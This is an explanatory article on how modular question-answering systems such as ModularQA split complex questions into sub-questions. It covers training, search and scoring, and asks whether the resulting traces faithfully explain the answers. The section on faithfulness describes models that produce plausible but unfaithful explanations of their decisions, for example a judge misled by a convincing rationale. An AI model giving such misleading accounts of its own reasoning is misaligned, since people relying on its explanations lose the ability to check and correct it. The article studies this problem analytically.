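# Answering complex questions through sub-questions: how modular systems work and whether their traces explain their answers

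## Complex questions, simple models and what counts as an explanation

Some question-answering systems use decomposition, which means splitting a complex question, one that needs several facts or a calculation, into simpler sub-questions. The system passes each sub-question to a sub-model, an existing model or program that can answer it. The sub-questions and their answers, in order, form the trace, which the system shows to the user as an explanation of the final answer. The approach grew out of reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a given text, and researchers have since applied it to large language models.

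ModularQA, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a system of this kind. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, illustrate it with a passage about a services sector that "decreased by 7.8 percent in 2002, before rebounding in 2003". The complex question is how many years the sector took to rebound. ModularQA answers it in three steps:

| Sub-question | Sub-model | Sub-answer |
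|---|---|---|
| In what year did the services sector rebound? | span extractor | 2003 |
| When did the services sector start to take a dip? | span extractor | 2002 |
| diff(2003, 2002) | symbolic calculator | 1 |

The span extractor is a neural network that answers a question by copying a stretch of text from a passage. The symbolic calculator is a hand-written program that computes differences, complements (100 minus a percentage) and comparisons. The next-question generator, another model, writes the sub-questions and picks the sub-model for each. Neither sub-model could have answered the complex question alone, because the passage gives two dates but no duration, and the calculator cannot extract the dates from the text. The question also doesn't say when to start measuring the rebound, so the generator had to add a starting point, which it did with the phrase "start to take a dip".

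A black-box model maps the passage and the question directly to "1". Its user can check that answer against the passage but can't see how the model reached it. With the trace, the user can see which dates were subtracted and dispute either one. This helps only if the trace accurately describes what the system did.

### Three datasets

The simple questions in this line of work mostly resemble those in SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage. One passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A system has to recognise that "under"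 introduces a cause, but it needs only that one sentence. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand, they found that 13.6 percent required combining several sentences.

If every question has an answer in the passage, a system can always guess. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which prevents this by adding over 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not. A strong system of the time dropped from 86 to 66 percent F1, a score explained below. Unanswerable questions matter for decomposition because a generator can easily write a sub-question that the passage does not answer. An extractor that always copies something would then pass a baseless sub-answer to the next step. Khot and colleagues trained their span extractor on all of SQuAD 2.0, including the unanswerable questions.

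*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides complex questions that require arithmetic. It uses Wikipedia passages with many numbers in them, a large share of them American football reports and history articles. Crowdworkers wrote its 96,567 questions, and could submit one only if BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model running in the background, got it wrong. In one passage, a painting sells for $16.3 million, "well above its $12 million high estimate", and the question is how many more dollars it sold for than the estimate. The answer is 4,300,000, but BiDAF copied out "$16.3 million". It had found the right place in the text but could not subtract. About two thirds of the answers in DROP are numbers. In 2019 the best existing system scored 32.7 percent F1, compared with 96.4 percent for expert humans.

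Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built the dataset in *HotpotQA* by showing crowdworkers two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time and asking for questions that need both. They collected 112,779 usable questions. One describes a musician in the band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album *Apple* came out, and the task is to name his earlier band. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the paragraph on the album *Return to Olympus* connects Wood with the answer, Malfunkshun. Wood is the bridge entity. A question with a bridge entity splits naturally into two sub-questions, the second of which contains the answer to the first. Other questions are comparisons, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Yang and colleagues estimated that about 6 percent of the questions they sampled needed only one of the two paragraphs, an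 early sign of the shortcuts that complicate comparisons between systems on this dataset.

The crowdworkers also marked the sentences they had relied on, which the dataset calls supporting facts. A system can therefore be scored on the supporting sentences it selects as well as on its answer. HotpotQA is still in use. For example, *KGCaRe* (2026), a paper on question answering with knowledge graphs, tests its method on 500 HotpotQA questions.

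### Exact match and F1

Two scores, exact match and F1, serve for all three datasets. In the version that Rajpurkar and colleagues defined for SQuAD, both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives a predicted answer full credit if it agrees completely with a reference answer and nothing otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and F1 combines the two:

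F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system predicts "monsoon trough". Without "the", the reference has four words. Both predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1. They make up half of its words, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

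The example comes from two people's actual answers to the same SQuAD question. Humans score only 77.0 percent exact match and 86.8 percent F1 on SQuAD's test set, mainly because of trivial differences like this one. A system that matches human performance on such data will therefore also score well below 100 percent.

Partial credit makes less sense for numbers. If the reference is "15,000 adherents" and the system predicts "60,000 adherents", the prediction scores 0.5 under SQuAD's rule because the noun matches. Dua and colleagues therefore set F1 on DROP to zero whenever the numbers disagree, so it is not quite the same measure as F1 on HotpotQA.

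Neither score measures how a system arrived at its answer. HotpotQA goes slightly further with a joint score, which multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the supporting sentences, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the products. In the setting with eight irrelevant paragraphs mixed in, the baseline system of Yang and colleagues scored 58.3 percent F1 on answers and 66.7 on supporting sentences. Its joint score was 40.9, which means it often got one of the two right and the other wrong.

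### Faithful, plausible and valid

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating two qualities people want from an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from an extra text generator attached to a model and trained on human-written explanations to justify whatever the model has decided. Its output will tend to read well because its training rewards that, but nothing makes the text reflect the model's computation.

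The difference can have serious consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Asking people whether an explanation is good does not test faithfulness. People who need the explanation do not already understand the model, so they can only report whether they find the explanation convincing. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better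 at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to what the model used.

They rule out human-made reference explanations for the similar reason that these describe what a model ought to do. By that standard, HotpotQA's supporting-facts score measures agreement with the crowdworkers. A system could identify all the right sentences and still compute its answer from something else.

Builders of modular systems can reply that nobody wrote the trace in the services-sector example after the fact, since the calculator returned 1 because it received 2003 and 2002. Khot and colleagues therefore call ModularQA's traces a faithful explanation, citing Jacovi and Goldberg for the term. The argument is good for the subtraction step. But Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that calling a design "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. They give the example of attention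 weights, the numbers in a neural network that govern how much each word contributes at a given stage. Many researchers took these for built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

What would a test look like? Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests then in use, without endorsing them all:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
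- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

The erasure test comes from the last of these. An experimenter deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. Interventions apply much the same idea to traces. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) states that if a model depends on its intermediate steps, changing a step that should matter will change the final answer in a predictable way. If the answer mostly stays the same, the trace is weak evidence about the computation.

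Hardly any method of explanation would pass every such test. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a determined critic can find them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is faithful enough for its intended use, instead of aiming for a verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful". They left it to others to develop a way to measure this. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

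The vocabulary is a further obstacle. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that researchers most often use "faithful" for text that is logically consistent with the question and the preceding steps. One could check that consistency without knowing which system produced the text, so it belongs with the next property, validity.

A trace is valid if its steps are true according to the source text and together suffice for the answer. Nwadike and colleagues define the term similarly, requiring each step to be correct by the rules of the domain and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier reserve "validity" for the absence of errors in an inference and use "groundedness" for truth to the given material, which helps distinguish errors in reading from errors in reasoning.

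People can judge an explanation's validity, unlike its faithfulness. For *Learning to Explain* (2020), crowdworkers saw a question, its answer and two facts. For example, one question was "What do rivers form by flowing over rocks?" The answer was "soil", and the facts were that rivers erode the rocks they flow over and that eroding rocks form soil. Workers decided whether the two facts together made a reasonable chain of reasoning, and could also reply that one fact was enough by itself or that the answer did not follow. Three workers judged each chain, and the dataset counts a chain without a majority verdict as invalid.

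A correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8 percent on olympiad-level mathematics. ModularQA did much better, though on much easier material and a tiny sample. Khot and colleagues inspected its traces for 40 questions and judged 93 percent of the 28 traces with correct answers valid. This is evidence that the steps were sound, but it does not show whether the system actually used them to reach its answers.

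An error that Khot and colleagues report from DROP shows how a trace can be faithful and plausible but still invalid. The question was about when a man named Killgrew married Catherine, and ModularQA produced the sub-question "When did Killgrew marry?", which leaves out Catherine. Suppose that the passage mentions two weddings and the span extractor copies the date of the wrong one. The trace is faithful because the system did send this sub-question to the extractor and use the date it returned. A reader without the passage will find the trace plausible. But it is invalid because the sub-question does not specify which marriage is meant.

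Suppose instead that a black-box model guesses the right date from some superficial cue, and a second model then writes a complete and correct derivation. That trace is valid and plausible but unfaithful. A trace can also lack plausibility. When asked which of two ancestral groups is smaller, ModularQA ends its trace with `if_then(12.2 < 6.1, Irish, Italian)`. The step is correct and the calculator carried it out, but it may not persuade a reader who has never seen program code.

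### Before ModularQA

Building a separate computation for each question goes back at least to neural module networks. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, used a parser to turn a question about an image, such as whether there is a red shape above a circle, into a layout of small neural modules. They trained the modules jointly. The modules exchange heat maps over the image, whereas ModularQA's components exchange text. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, brought sub-questions in words to HotpotQA with a system called DecompRC. It forms sub-questions by extracting parts of the complex question and editing them lightly, and needed only 400 annotated examples to learn this. It then passes the sub-questions to an off-the-shelf reading-comprehension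 model and chooses among several decompositions after each has produced an answer. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, introduced BREAK, a dataset that pairs 83,978 questions from ten existing datasets with decompositions written by crowdworkers. Khot and colleagues also used sub-questions in words, but they let the generator use words that the complex question does not contain and trained it without human-written decompositions.

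## How a next-question generator and its sub-models reach an answer

ModularQA decomposes a complex question one step at a time. The next-question generator writes a sub-question, a sub-model answers it, and the generator then writes the next sub-question with that answer available. Questions with a bridge entity require this order. In an example published with Khot and colleagues' code, the system has to find when the magazine that Wallace Hester worked for ran. The generator first writes "What magazine did Hester work for?" and the span extractor returns "Vanity Fair". The generator needs that name to write the next sub-question, "When did the second Vanity Fair run?"

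### The loop

Let q be the complex question, p the passage and G the generator. Step i of the loop has two parts:

(sᵢ, qᵢ) = G(q, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁)

aᵢ = sᵢ(qᵢ, p)

The generator maps the complex question and all earlier sub-questions and sub-answers to a pair, which consists of a sub-model sᵢ and the next sub-question qᵢ. That sub-model then produces the sub-answer aᵢ. The loop repeats until the generator produces an end marker instead of a sub-question, and the last sub-answer becomes the output. For the question about the services sector, the loop runs four times:

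| Step | Earlier sub-answers | Generator's output | Sub-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | span extractor: In what year did the services sector rebound? | 2003 |
| 2 | 2003 | span extractor: When did the services sector start to take a dip? | 2002 |
| 3 | 2003, 2002 | calculator: diff(2003, 2002) | 1 |
| 4 | 2003, 2002, 1 | end marker | (output: 1) |

Only the span extractor reads the passage p. The generator works from the complex question, the sub-answers so far and what it learned in training. It produced "start to take a dip" without access to the sentence about the 7.8 percent decrease, presumably because it had learned that a rebound follows a fall. Because it lacks the passage, the generator often has to guess which sub-question the passage can answer, which is one reason ModularQA tries many of them.

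No component checks or rewrites the final answer. If the generator produced the end marker after the first step, ModularQA would output 2003 as the number of years.

Recent systems use much the same loop with large language models and a retrieval program, such as a search engine, that finds relevant passages in a large collection. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) generates one sub-question at a time from the original question and the question-answer pairs so far, and stops when those pairs are enough to answer the original question. It also requires each sub-question to name every entity it is about, as in "When did the second Vanity Fair run?" rather than "When did it run?" This lets the system store the answer and reuse it when a later user's question leads to a sub-question with the same meaning.

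*Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CoRAG, a system in which one language model writes the sub-questions, answers them from retrieved documents and writes the final answer. By default it runs for a fixed number of steps. In a variant, the model predicts after each step whether it has enough information to stop, which saves computation but lowers accuracy. Unlike ModularQA, CoRAG writes the final answer in a separate step, using all the sub-questions and their answers along with the documents retrieved for the original question, so a poor last sub-answer need not become the output.

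### The two sub-models and the routing between them

The span extractor is a RoBERTa-Large model that Khot and colleagues trained on SQuAD 2.0. RoBERTa is a neural network trained on large amounts of general text, which others can train further for a particular task. To extract an answer, the model estimates how likely each word of the passage is to begin the answer and how likely each is to end it, then selects the most probable stretch of text. Because SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions, the model can also indicate that the passage contains no answer.

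HotpotQA questions come with several paragraphs. The span extractor reads each one separately, and the system uses the most probable answer. Because the extractor cannot combine paragraphs, information can pass between them only through the text of the sub-questions. In the Mother Love Bone example, the second sub-question would have to include the name Andrew Wood.

Picking the most probable answer across paragraphs can fail because the extractor calculates probabilities within one paragraph at a time, and an irrelevant paragraph may contain a phrase that looks like a good answer. The comparison works only if the extractor gives a high probability to "no answer" for such paragraphs.

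The symbolic calculator has three operations:

| Operation | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| diff(X, Y) | the difference between X and Y | diff(2003, 2002) gives 1 |
| not(X) | 100 minus X | not(12.4) gives 87.6 |
| if_then(X < Y, A, B) | A if the comparison is true, otherwise B | if_then(12.2 < 6.1, Irish, Italian) gives Italian |

The example for `not` is a question about the percentage of jobs that were not in wholesale. The span extractor found the 12.4 percent that were, and the calculator subtracted that from 100 to get 87.6. None of the operations counts or adds, so ModularQA has no direct way to answer a question such as how many touchdowns a team scored in total. Khot and colleagues trained and tested the system on subsets of DROP and HotpotQA, so its scores do not measure performance on either full dataset.

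The generator also handles routing, the choice of sub-model, so no separate component is needed. It is a BART-Large model, of roughly the same generation as RoBERTa but built to produce text. It begins each sub-question with a prefix, `(squad)` for the span extractor or `(math)` for the calculator. A program reads the prefix and sends the rest of the text to the corresponding sub-model. The generator learned to write the prefix along with the sub-question from training examples that contain both.

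The generator has to phrase each request in a form that the sub-model can handle. The span extractor needs an ordinary question in the style of SQuAD, and the calculator needs an expression with the right values in the right places. The generator copies these values from earlier sub-answers. The calculator never makes an arithmetic mistake, but if the generator gives it the wrong two numbers, it will subtract them without reporting an error.

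### Searching for the best chain

The simplest way to run the loop is greedy decoding, in which the generator produces its most likely sub-question at each step. ModularQA instead samples several different sub-questions and uses best-first search to choose among the resulting chains of sub-questions and sub-answers. The chosen chain becomes the trace, so the reader does not see the others.

The search works as follows:

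1. Start with a chain that contains only the complex question.
2. Take the unfinished chain with the lowest score (lower is better) and sample several possible next sub-questions for it.
3. Send each sub-question to its sub-model and store the result as a new, longer chain.
4. Repeat until no unfinished chain can beat the best finished one.

Khot and colleagues give two different figures for how many sub-questions the generator samples at the first step, 15 in their paper's appendix and 10 in a footnote. In both versions, the number halves at each later step. If fractions round down, the larger setting allows 15 × 7 × 3 = 315 chains with three sub-questions, and the smaller one allows 10 × 5 × 2 = 100. Both settings leave one sample for the fourth step, where these chains need their end marker.

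To build all 315 chains, the sub-models would have to answer 15 + 105 + 315 = 435 sub-questions for one complex question. In practice they answer fewer, because some samples are identical, some chains end early and the search drops others. Even so, Khot and colleagues warn users of their code that inference is slow, although it is easy to spread over many processors.

One of the score's two parts is a penalty for new words, meaning words in the sub-questions that are not in the complex question. A sub-question with many new words has probably drifted from what the user wanted to know. Some new words are necessary, as "dip" was for the services sector, so the search penalises them rather than forbidding them.

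The other part comes from the chain scorer, a second RoBERTa-Large model that estimates whether a finished chain has led to the right answer. To train it, Khot and colleagues ran the generator and labelled each chain it produced as correct if its final answer had an F1 above 0.2. An answer in words can pass this threshold with little overlap. If the reference has four words and the prediction has five, a single shared word gives an F1 of 0.22. A wrong number would not pass if the labels follow DROP's version of F1, which gives it a score of zero.

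The scorer takes the complex question, the sub-questions and the sub-answers as input, again without the passage. It can learn that a question beginning with "How many years" rarely has the answer 2003, but it cannot check whether the services sector declined in 2002. Its training labels also depend only on the final answer, so a chain that reached the right answer through wrong steps counted as a good example.

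The search adds the two parts together, with a weight of 10 on the chain scorer:

score = new-word penalty + 10 × estimated probability that the answer is wrong

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each new content word adds a 1-point penalty, calculator steps add none, and "year" and "years" count as the same word. The table compares the three-step chain for the services sector with a rival that stops too early. The rival and the probabilities are invented.

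| Chain | New words | Probability of a wrong answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| rebound: 2003; start of dip: 2002; difference: 1 | 2 ("start", "dip") | 0.10 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| rebound: 2003; end | 0 | 0.95 | 0 + 9.5 = 9.5 |

If chains were ranked only by how few new words they introduce, the short chain would win, because it uses only words from the question. The chain scorer reverses the order because a calendar year is an implausible answer to "How many years". The short chain would win only if the scorer assigned it a probability of being wrong below 0.3.

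Suppose the search has finished the three-step chain, with its score of 3, and still has an unfinished chain whose only sub-question is "When did financial firms and tourism businesses begin shrinking?" This sub-question contains six new content words, so the chain already has a score of 6. Its score cannot fall, because further sub-questions can only add new words and the chain scorer's part is never negative. Since the final score will be higher than 3, the search can drop the chain without completing it. This pruning never discards the lowest-scoring chain among those the generator could sample, though that chain's answer may still be wrong if the score is a poor measure of correctness.

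### What greedy decoding costs

Without the search, ModularQA gets much worse. The results that Khot and colleagues report for greedy decoding amount to these losses:

| Dataset | F1 with search | F1 with greedy decoding | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP subset | 87.9 | 60.2 | 27.7 |
| HotpotQA subset | 61.8 | 42.4 | 19.4 |

With greedy decoding, the system loses just under a third of its score on both datasets. Greedy decoding also leaves the chain scorer with only one chain, so these figures measure the combined effect of sampling and scoring, not how much each contributes.

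Part of the loss could come from the span extractor, since a sub-question with slightly different wording may get a better answer from the same passage. A follow-up by four of the five ModularQA authors removes this possibility. Khot, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Hey AI, Can You Solve Complex Tasks by Talking to Agents?*, built CommaQA, a synthetic benchmark whose sub-models are small Python programs. Each program looks up facts in an invented knowledge base and makes no errors on questions that fit its patterns. The entities have made-up names such as Calcid and Lobsteroid, so that a language model cannot answer from memory. The researchers trained a generator of the ModularQA type on correct decompositions and compared greedy decoding with a search that keeps five sub-questions per step:

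| Part of CommaQA | Greedy accuracy (%) | Accuracy with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: the question spells out the steps | 75.4 | 100 |
| Implicit: the steps are not in the question | 36.0 | 100 |
| Numeric: the steps include calculations or comparisons | 100 | 100 |

Khot and colleagues point out that greedy decoding failed on the two parts where the same question can require different decompositions. For example, to answer what objects Calcid has helped to make, the system must find the company Calcid founded, then the materials it produces, then the objects made of those materials. For another person, the same wording may require a route through the technologies that person developed. Each style of question has three such routes, and the right one depends on facts that the generator does not have access to. A greedy generator can follow only one route, and its accuracy of 36.0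 percent is close to the one in three that guessing would give.

In later systems, greedy decoding often costs much less. CoRAG is a language model with 8 billion parameters that searches 36 million passages from Wikipedia. With up to six steps, Wang and colleagues measured the following F1 scores, where 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue are two other datasets of questions that need several facts:

| Decoding | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
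|---|---|---|---|
| One step, greedy | 63.2 | 62.3 | 29.3 |
| Six steps, greedy | 67.5 | 75.5 | 38.5 |
| Six steps, tree search | 69.0 | 76.4 | 40.3 |

Tree search adds between 0.9 and 1.8 points here, while going from one step to six adds between 4.3 and 13.2. Like ModularQA, CoRAG needs a substitute for the right answer when it compares chains. It ranks chains higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the sentence "No relevant information found".

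CoRAG is only loosely comparable to ModularQA because it is a much larger model and works from different documents. It probably depends less on search for two reasons. It can reword a sub-question at the next step if retrieval fails, and it can disregard a useless sub-answer because it writes its final answer from the whole chain. A greedy ModularQA chain has no comparable way to recover from a bad sub-question.

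Training also matters, and it can improve retrieval more than beam search does. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) studies retrieval models that build up a chain of passages, with each new search depending on the passages so far. The usual training method, teacher forcing, shows the model only chains whose earlier steps are correct, so it is poorly prepared for its own errors. The alternative is to train it on chains it has produced itself. The paper measured how often the top five passages included everything needed for a MuSiQue question, with greedy decoding and with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial chains at each step. With teacher forcing, a beam of four chains raised the figure from 44.6 to 46.3 percent. The model trained on its own chains reached 50.5 percent with greedy decoding, and beam search raised that only to 50.7 percent while using about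 three times as many queries.

That result does not extend to every system. The model in *Retrieval as Exploration* (2025) has no separate retrieval program. It finds passages by generating their text piece by piece, and it can generate only text that occurs in the collection. A wrong beginning is difficult to undo. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match was 21 percent with greedy decoding, 23 percent with beam search, and 54 percent with a tree search that repeatedly restarts from the beginning. Beam search helped little because it also commits to a beginning early. ModularQA's best-first search is more like the tree search because it keeps unfinished chains and can return to an early one when later ones score badly.

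A system can also limit the damage from a bad sub-question by declining to answer it. *Hi-Q* (2026) tests whether generating several alternative decompositions, running each to the end and taking a majority vote improves results. The gains on MuSiQue were small, which the paper attributes to how the system handles a sub-question that the documents don't answer. The system returns "unresolved" and refines the question further instead of continuing with a wrong value. ModularQA's span extractor has a basic form of the same ability because its training data, SQuAD 2.0, includes unanswerable questions.

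### Where ModularQA still fails

Khot and colleagues examined 30 of ModularQA's errors on DROP. They attributed 16 to the decomposition, 10 to a sub-model that gave a wrong answer to a reasonable sub-question, and 4 to other causes. A decomposition can fail by omitting a detail, as when the sub-question about Killgrew's marriage left out Catherine. The calculator does not make arithmetic mistakes, so the sub-model errors probably come mainly from the span extractor. Decomposition errors made up 53 percent of the sample, but with only 30 cases, a standard 95 percent interval for that share runs from about 36 to 70 percent.

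Decomposition is still a weak point in current systems. *Reasoning in Trees* (2026) identifies two main ways language models fail on questions that need several facts, even with access to retrieved documents: they write imprecise sub-questions, and they carry early errors into later steps.

A generator can also produce a sensible sub-question in a form that no sub-model accepts. Khot and colleagues tested their CommaQA generator on complex questions that combine familiar steps in new ways. Even with search, accuracy on the explicit part fell from 100 to 79.4 percent, mainly because the generator produced sub-questions outside the sub-models' range. For example, it produced a question about the directors "in" a movie when the available pattern was "Which movies has … directed?" CommaQA's pattern-matching programs are unusually strict about wording, and a neural span extractor would handle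 more variation.

On HotpotQA, by contrast, about 65 percent of the errors came from questions that require a sub-question with several answers or a yes-or-no answer. The span extractor returns one unbroken stretch of text, so it cannot list films whose titles are scattered over a paragraph, or answer "yes" if the word is not in the passage. Sampling more chains does not help, because every chain depends on the same two sub-models. Khot and colleagues concluded from this figure that HotpotQA is unsuitable for studying how a system learns to use existing sub-models, since those sub-models cannot solve many of its questions in any combination.

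They designed CommaQA's sub-models to return lists, yes-or-no answers and maps, which link each item to one or more values. This creates a new difficulty, because a sub-model that answers questions about one person cannot take a list of ten people as input. The generator therefore also writes an operation that specifies how to apply the sub-question to the earlier answers. One CommaQA question is who threw discuses shorter than 51.8. The solution has four steps:

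| Operation | Sub-question | Result (extract) |
|---|---|---|
| ask once | Who threw discus? | Lobsteroid, Karfman, … |
| ask for each person | What were the lengths of the throws? | Lobsteroid: 65.6, 46.0; … |
| ask for each person's list of lengths | What is the smallest value? | Lobsteroid: 46.0; Karfman: 51.8; … |
| keep the people for whom the answer is yes | Is the value less than 51.8? | Lobsteroid, … |

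Karfman is excluded at the last step because 51.8 is not less than 51.8. ModularQA could not solve the question this way even with a perfect generator, since its span extractor would return only one name at the first step. The additional operations make such questions solvable, but they also enlarge the space the generator has to search. Counting simple format changes, such as removing duplicates from a list, there are about 20 operations, and at each step the generator has to choose an operation, a sub-model and a sub-question.

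## Training the generator without human-written decompositions

To train the next-question generator, Khot and colleagues needed examples that pair a complex question and the steps so far with a suitable next sub-question. No dataset had such examples in the form their sub-models accept, so they produced them automatically, starting from the sub-models. The span extractor learned from SQuAD, so it can probably answer most questions that resemble those in SQuAD. A second model that learns to write SQuAD-style questions will therefore tend to write ones the extractor can answer. Khot and colleagues call this second model a sub-task question model and use it only to prepare the generator's training data.

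### The question writer and the calculator's questions

The question writer is a BART-Large model, like the generator. Khot and colleagues trained it on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to write a question from a passage, an answer and a list of words. They call these inputs hints. Given only the passage, the model could write many valid questions, but few would be useful as a step towards a particular answer.

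During training, the word list consists of the content words of the real SQuAD question (mainly its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers) plus two to seven irrelevant words from other questions about the same paragraph. The irrelevant words prepare the model for later, when the list comes from a complex question and only some of the words belong in any one sub-question. For the services sector, the list is "service", "sector", "year" and "rebound", but a sub-question about the year of the decline doesn't need "rebound".

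For each step of a complex question, the model writes five candidate questions. The span extractor then answers them, and Khot and colleagues discard every candidate whose answer does not overlap with the expected one. This filter removes questions that are too vague or that the extractor cannot handle. It also favors questions that suit this particular extractor, including its quirks.

A program, rather than a neural model, writes the questions for the calculator. It lists every expression it can form from the available numbers and dates, runs each one, and keeps those that return the expected result.

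### Hints for five types of question

In SQuAD, each question comes with its answer. For a complex question, only the final answer is available, and the intermediate answers are missing. Khot and colleagues fill them in with hand-written rules, an approach known as distant supervision, in which a program infers training labels from related information. They wrote rules for five types of question:

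| Type | Example | Source of the intermediate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | How many years did it take for the services sector to rebound? | every pair of numbers or dates whose difference is the final answer |
| Comparison | Which ancestral group is smaller: Irish or Italian? | a number or date mentioned near each of the two entities |
| Complementation | How many percent of the national population does not live in Bangkok? | a number that equals 100 minus the final answer |
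| Composition | Where was the 44th President born? | the title of the paragraph that contains the answer, if the other paragraph mentions it |
| Conjunction | Who is a politician and an actor? | the final answer, which both sub-questions share |

Text patterns identify question types in DROP. For example, "how many years" or "how many … longer … than" suggests a difference question. The rules for composition and conjunction apply to HotpotQA.

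In the services-sector passage, 2002 and 2003 differ by 1, which is the final answer. The rules therefore produce these hints, and the question writer and the calculator program turn them into sub-questions:

| Step | Expected answer | Word list | Resulting sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2003 | service, sector, year, rebound | In what year did the services sector rebound? |
| 2 | 2002 | service, sector, year, rebound | When did the services sector start to take a dip? |
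| 3 | 1 | diff, 2003, 2002 | diff(2003, 2002) |

The phrase "start to take a dip" is not in the word list. The question writer could produce it because, unlike the generator, it has the passage as input, which mentions a decrease in 2002.

One composition question from HotpotQA is about the nationality of the animator and artist who directed the Simpsons episode "Little Big Girl". The answer, "American", occurs only in the paragraph about the director, Raymond S. Persi. The rule searches the paragraph about the episode for the title of the Persi paragraph, finds his name, and makes it the expected answer of the first step. The word list for each step leaves out words that occur only in the other step's paragraph, and the list for the second step also includes Persi's name. (The formula in the body of the paper selects the wrong words for this purpose, but a caption in the appendix gives the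 version that fits.) The resulting sub-questions are "Who directed 'Little Big Girl'?" and "What nationality was Raymond S?" The second omits his surname, but the passage mentions nobody else the name could refer to.

This rule works only because crowdworkers recorded which two paragraphs are needed to answer each HotpotQA question. ModularQA therefore still relies on human labels, even though it does not use human-written decompositions.

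For a comparison question such as "Which ancestral group is smaller: Irish or Italian?", the program forms both `if_then(12.2 > 6.1, Irish, Italian)` and `if_then(12.2 < 6.1, Irish, Italian)`, and keeps the one that returns the right answer, Italian. The generator can then learn that "smaller" goes with "<" without a rule for it. But one of the two expressions will return "Italian" for any two unequal numbers, even if they have nothing to do with the size of the groups. Checking the final answer therefore can't expose a wrong pair of numbers, so only the other checks can catch that error.

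### From chains to training data

Khot and colleagues link the surviving sub-questions into chains. With five candidates per step, one pair of numbers can produce up to 25 chains, each with two text questions followed by a calculator step. Every sub-question in a chain has the expected answer, but the chain may still be a poor decomposition. Their example is the complex question "When was the 44th US President born?" with the sub-question "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" The extractor can answer this sub-question, but the complex question doesn't mention Hawaii, and the generator has no passage to take the word from.

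They therefore calculate three statistics for each chain:

- **New words:** the content words in the sub-questions that occur in neither the complex question nor an earlier sub-answer, divided by the number of words in the complex question.
- **Uncovered words:** the content words of the complex question that no sub-question contains, divided by the same number.
- **Unused answers:** the number of sub-answers that share no word with a later sub-question or with the final answer.

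A chain becomes training data only if the shares of new words and uncovered words are each below 0.3 and add up to less than 0.4, and every answer is used. Khot and colleagues set these thresholds early in development and report that small changes made little difference.

In the services-sector chain, "start" and "dip" are new and the complex question has 12 words, so the share of new words is 2/12, or 0.17. In the "Little Big Girl" chain, no words are new, but the sub-questions leave out "Simpsons", "episode", "animator" and "artist". The complex question has 16 words, so the uncovered share is 4/16, or 0.25. Both chains pass when the denominator includes every word of the complex question, but both would fail if only content words counted. With every word counted, the filter is fairly lenient, since "Hawaii" alone would add only 1/7, or 0.14.

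The test for unused answers is also lenient, because one shared word is enough for an answer to count as used. "Raymond" in the second sub-question makes Persi's full name count as used. In a conjunction chain, the second sub-question does not mention the first answer, but the chain passes because the final answer repeats it.

Each chain then supplies one training example per step, plus one for the end marker. Khot and colleagues use at most 50 chains per complex question. Without this limit, a passage full of numbers would dominate the training data, because many pairs of those numbers would have the right difference.

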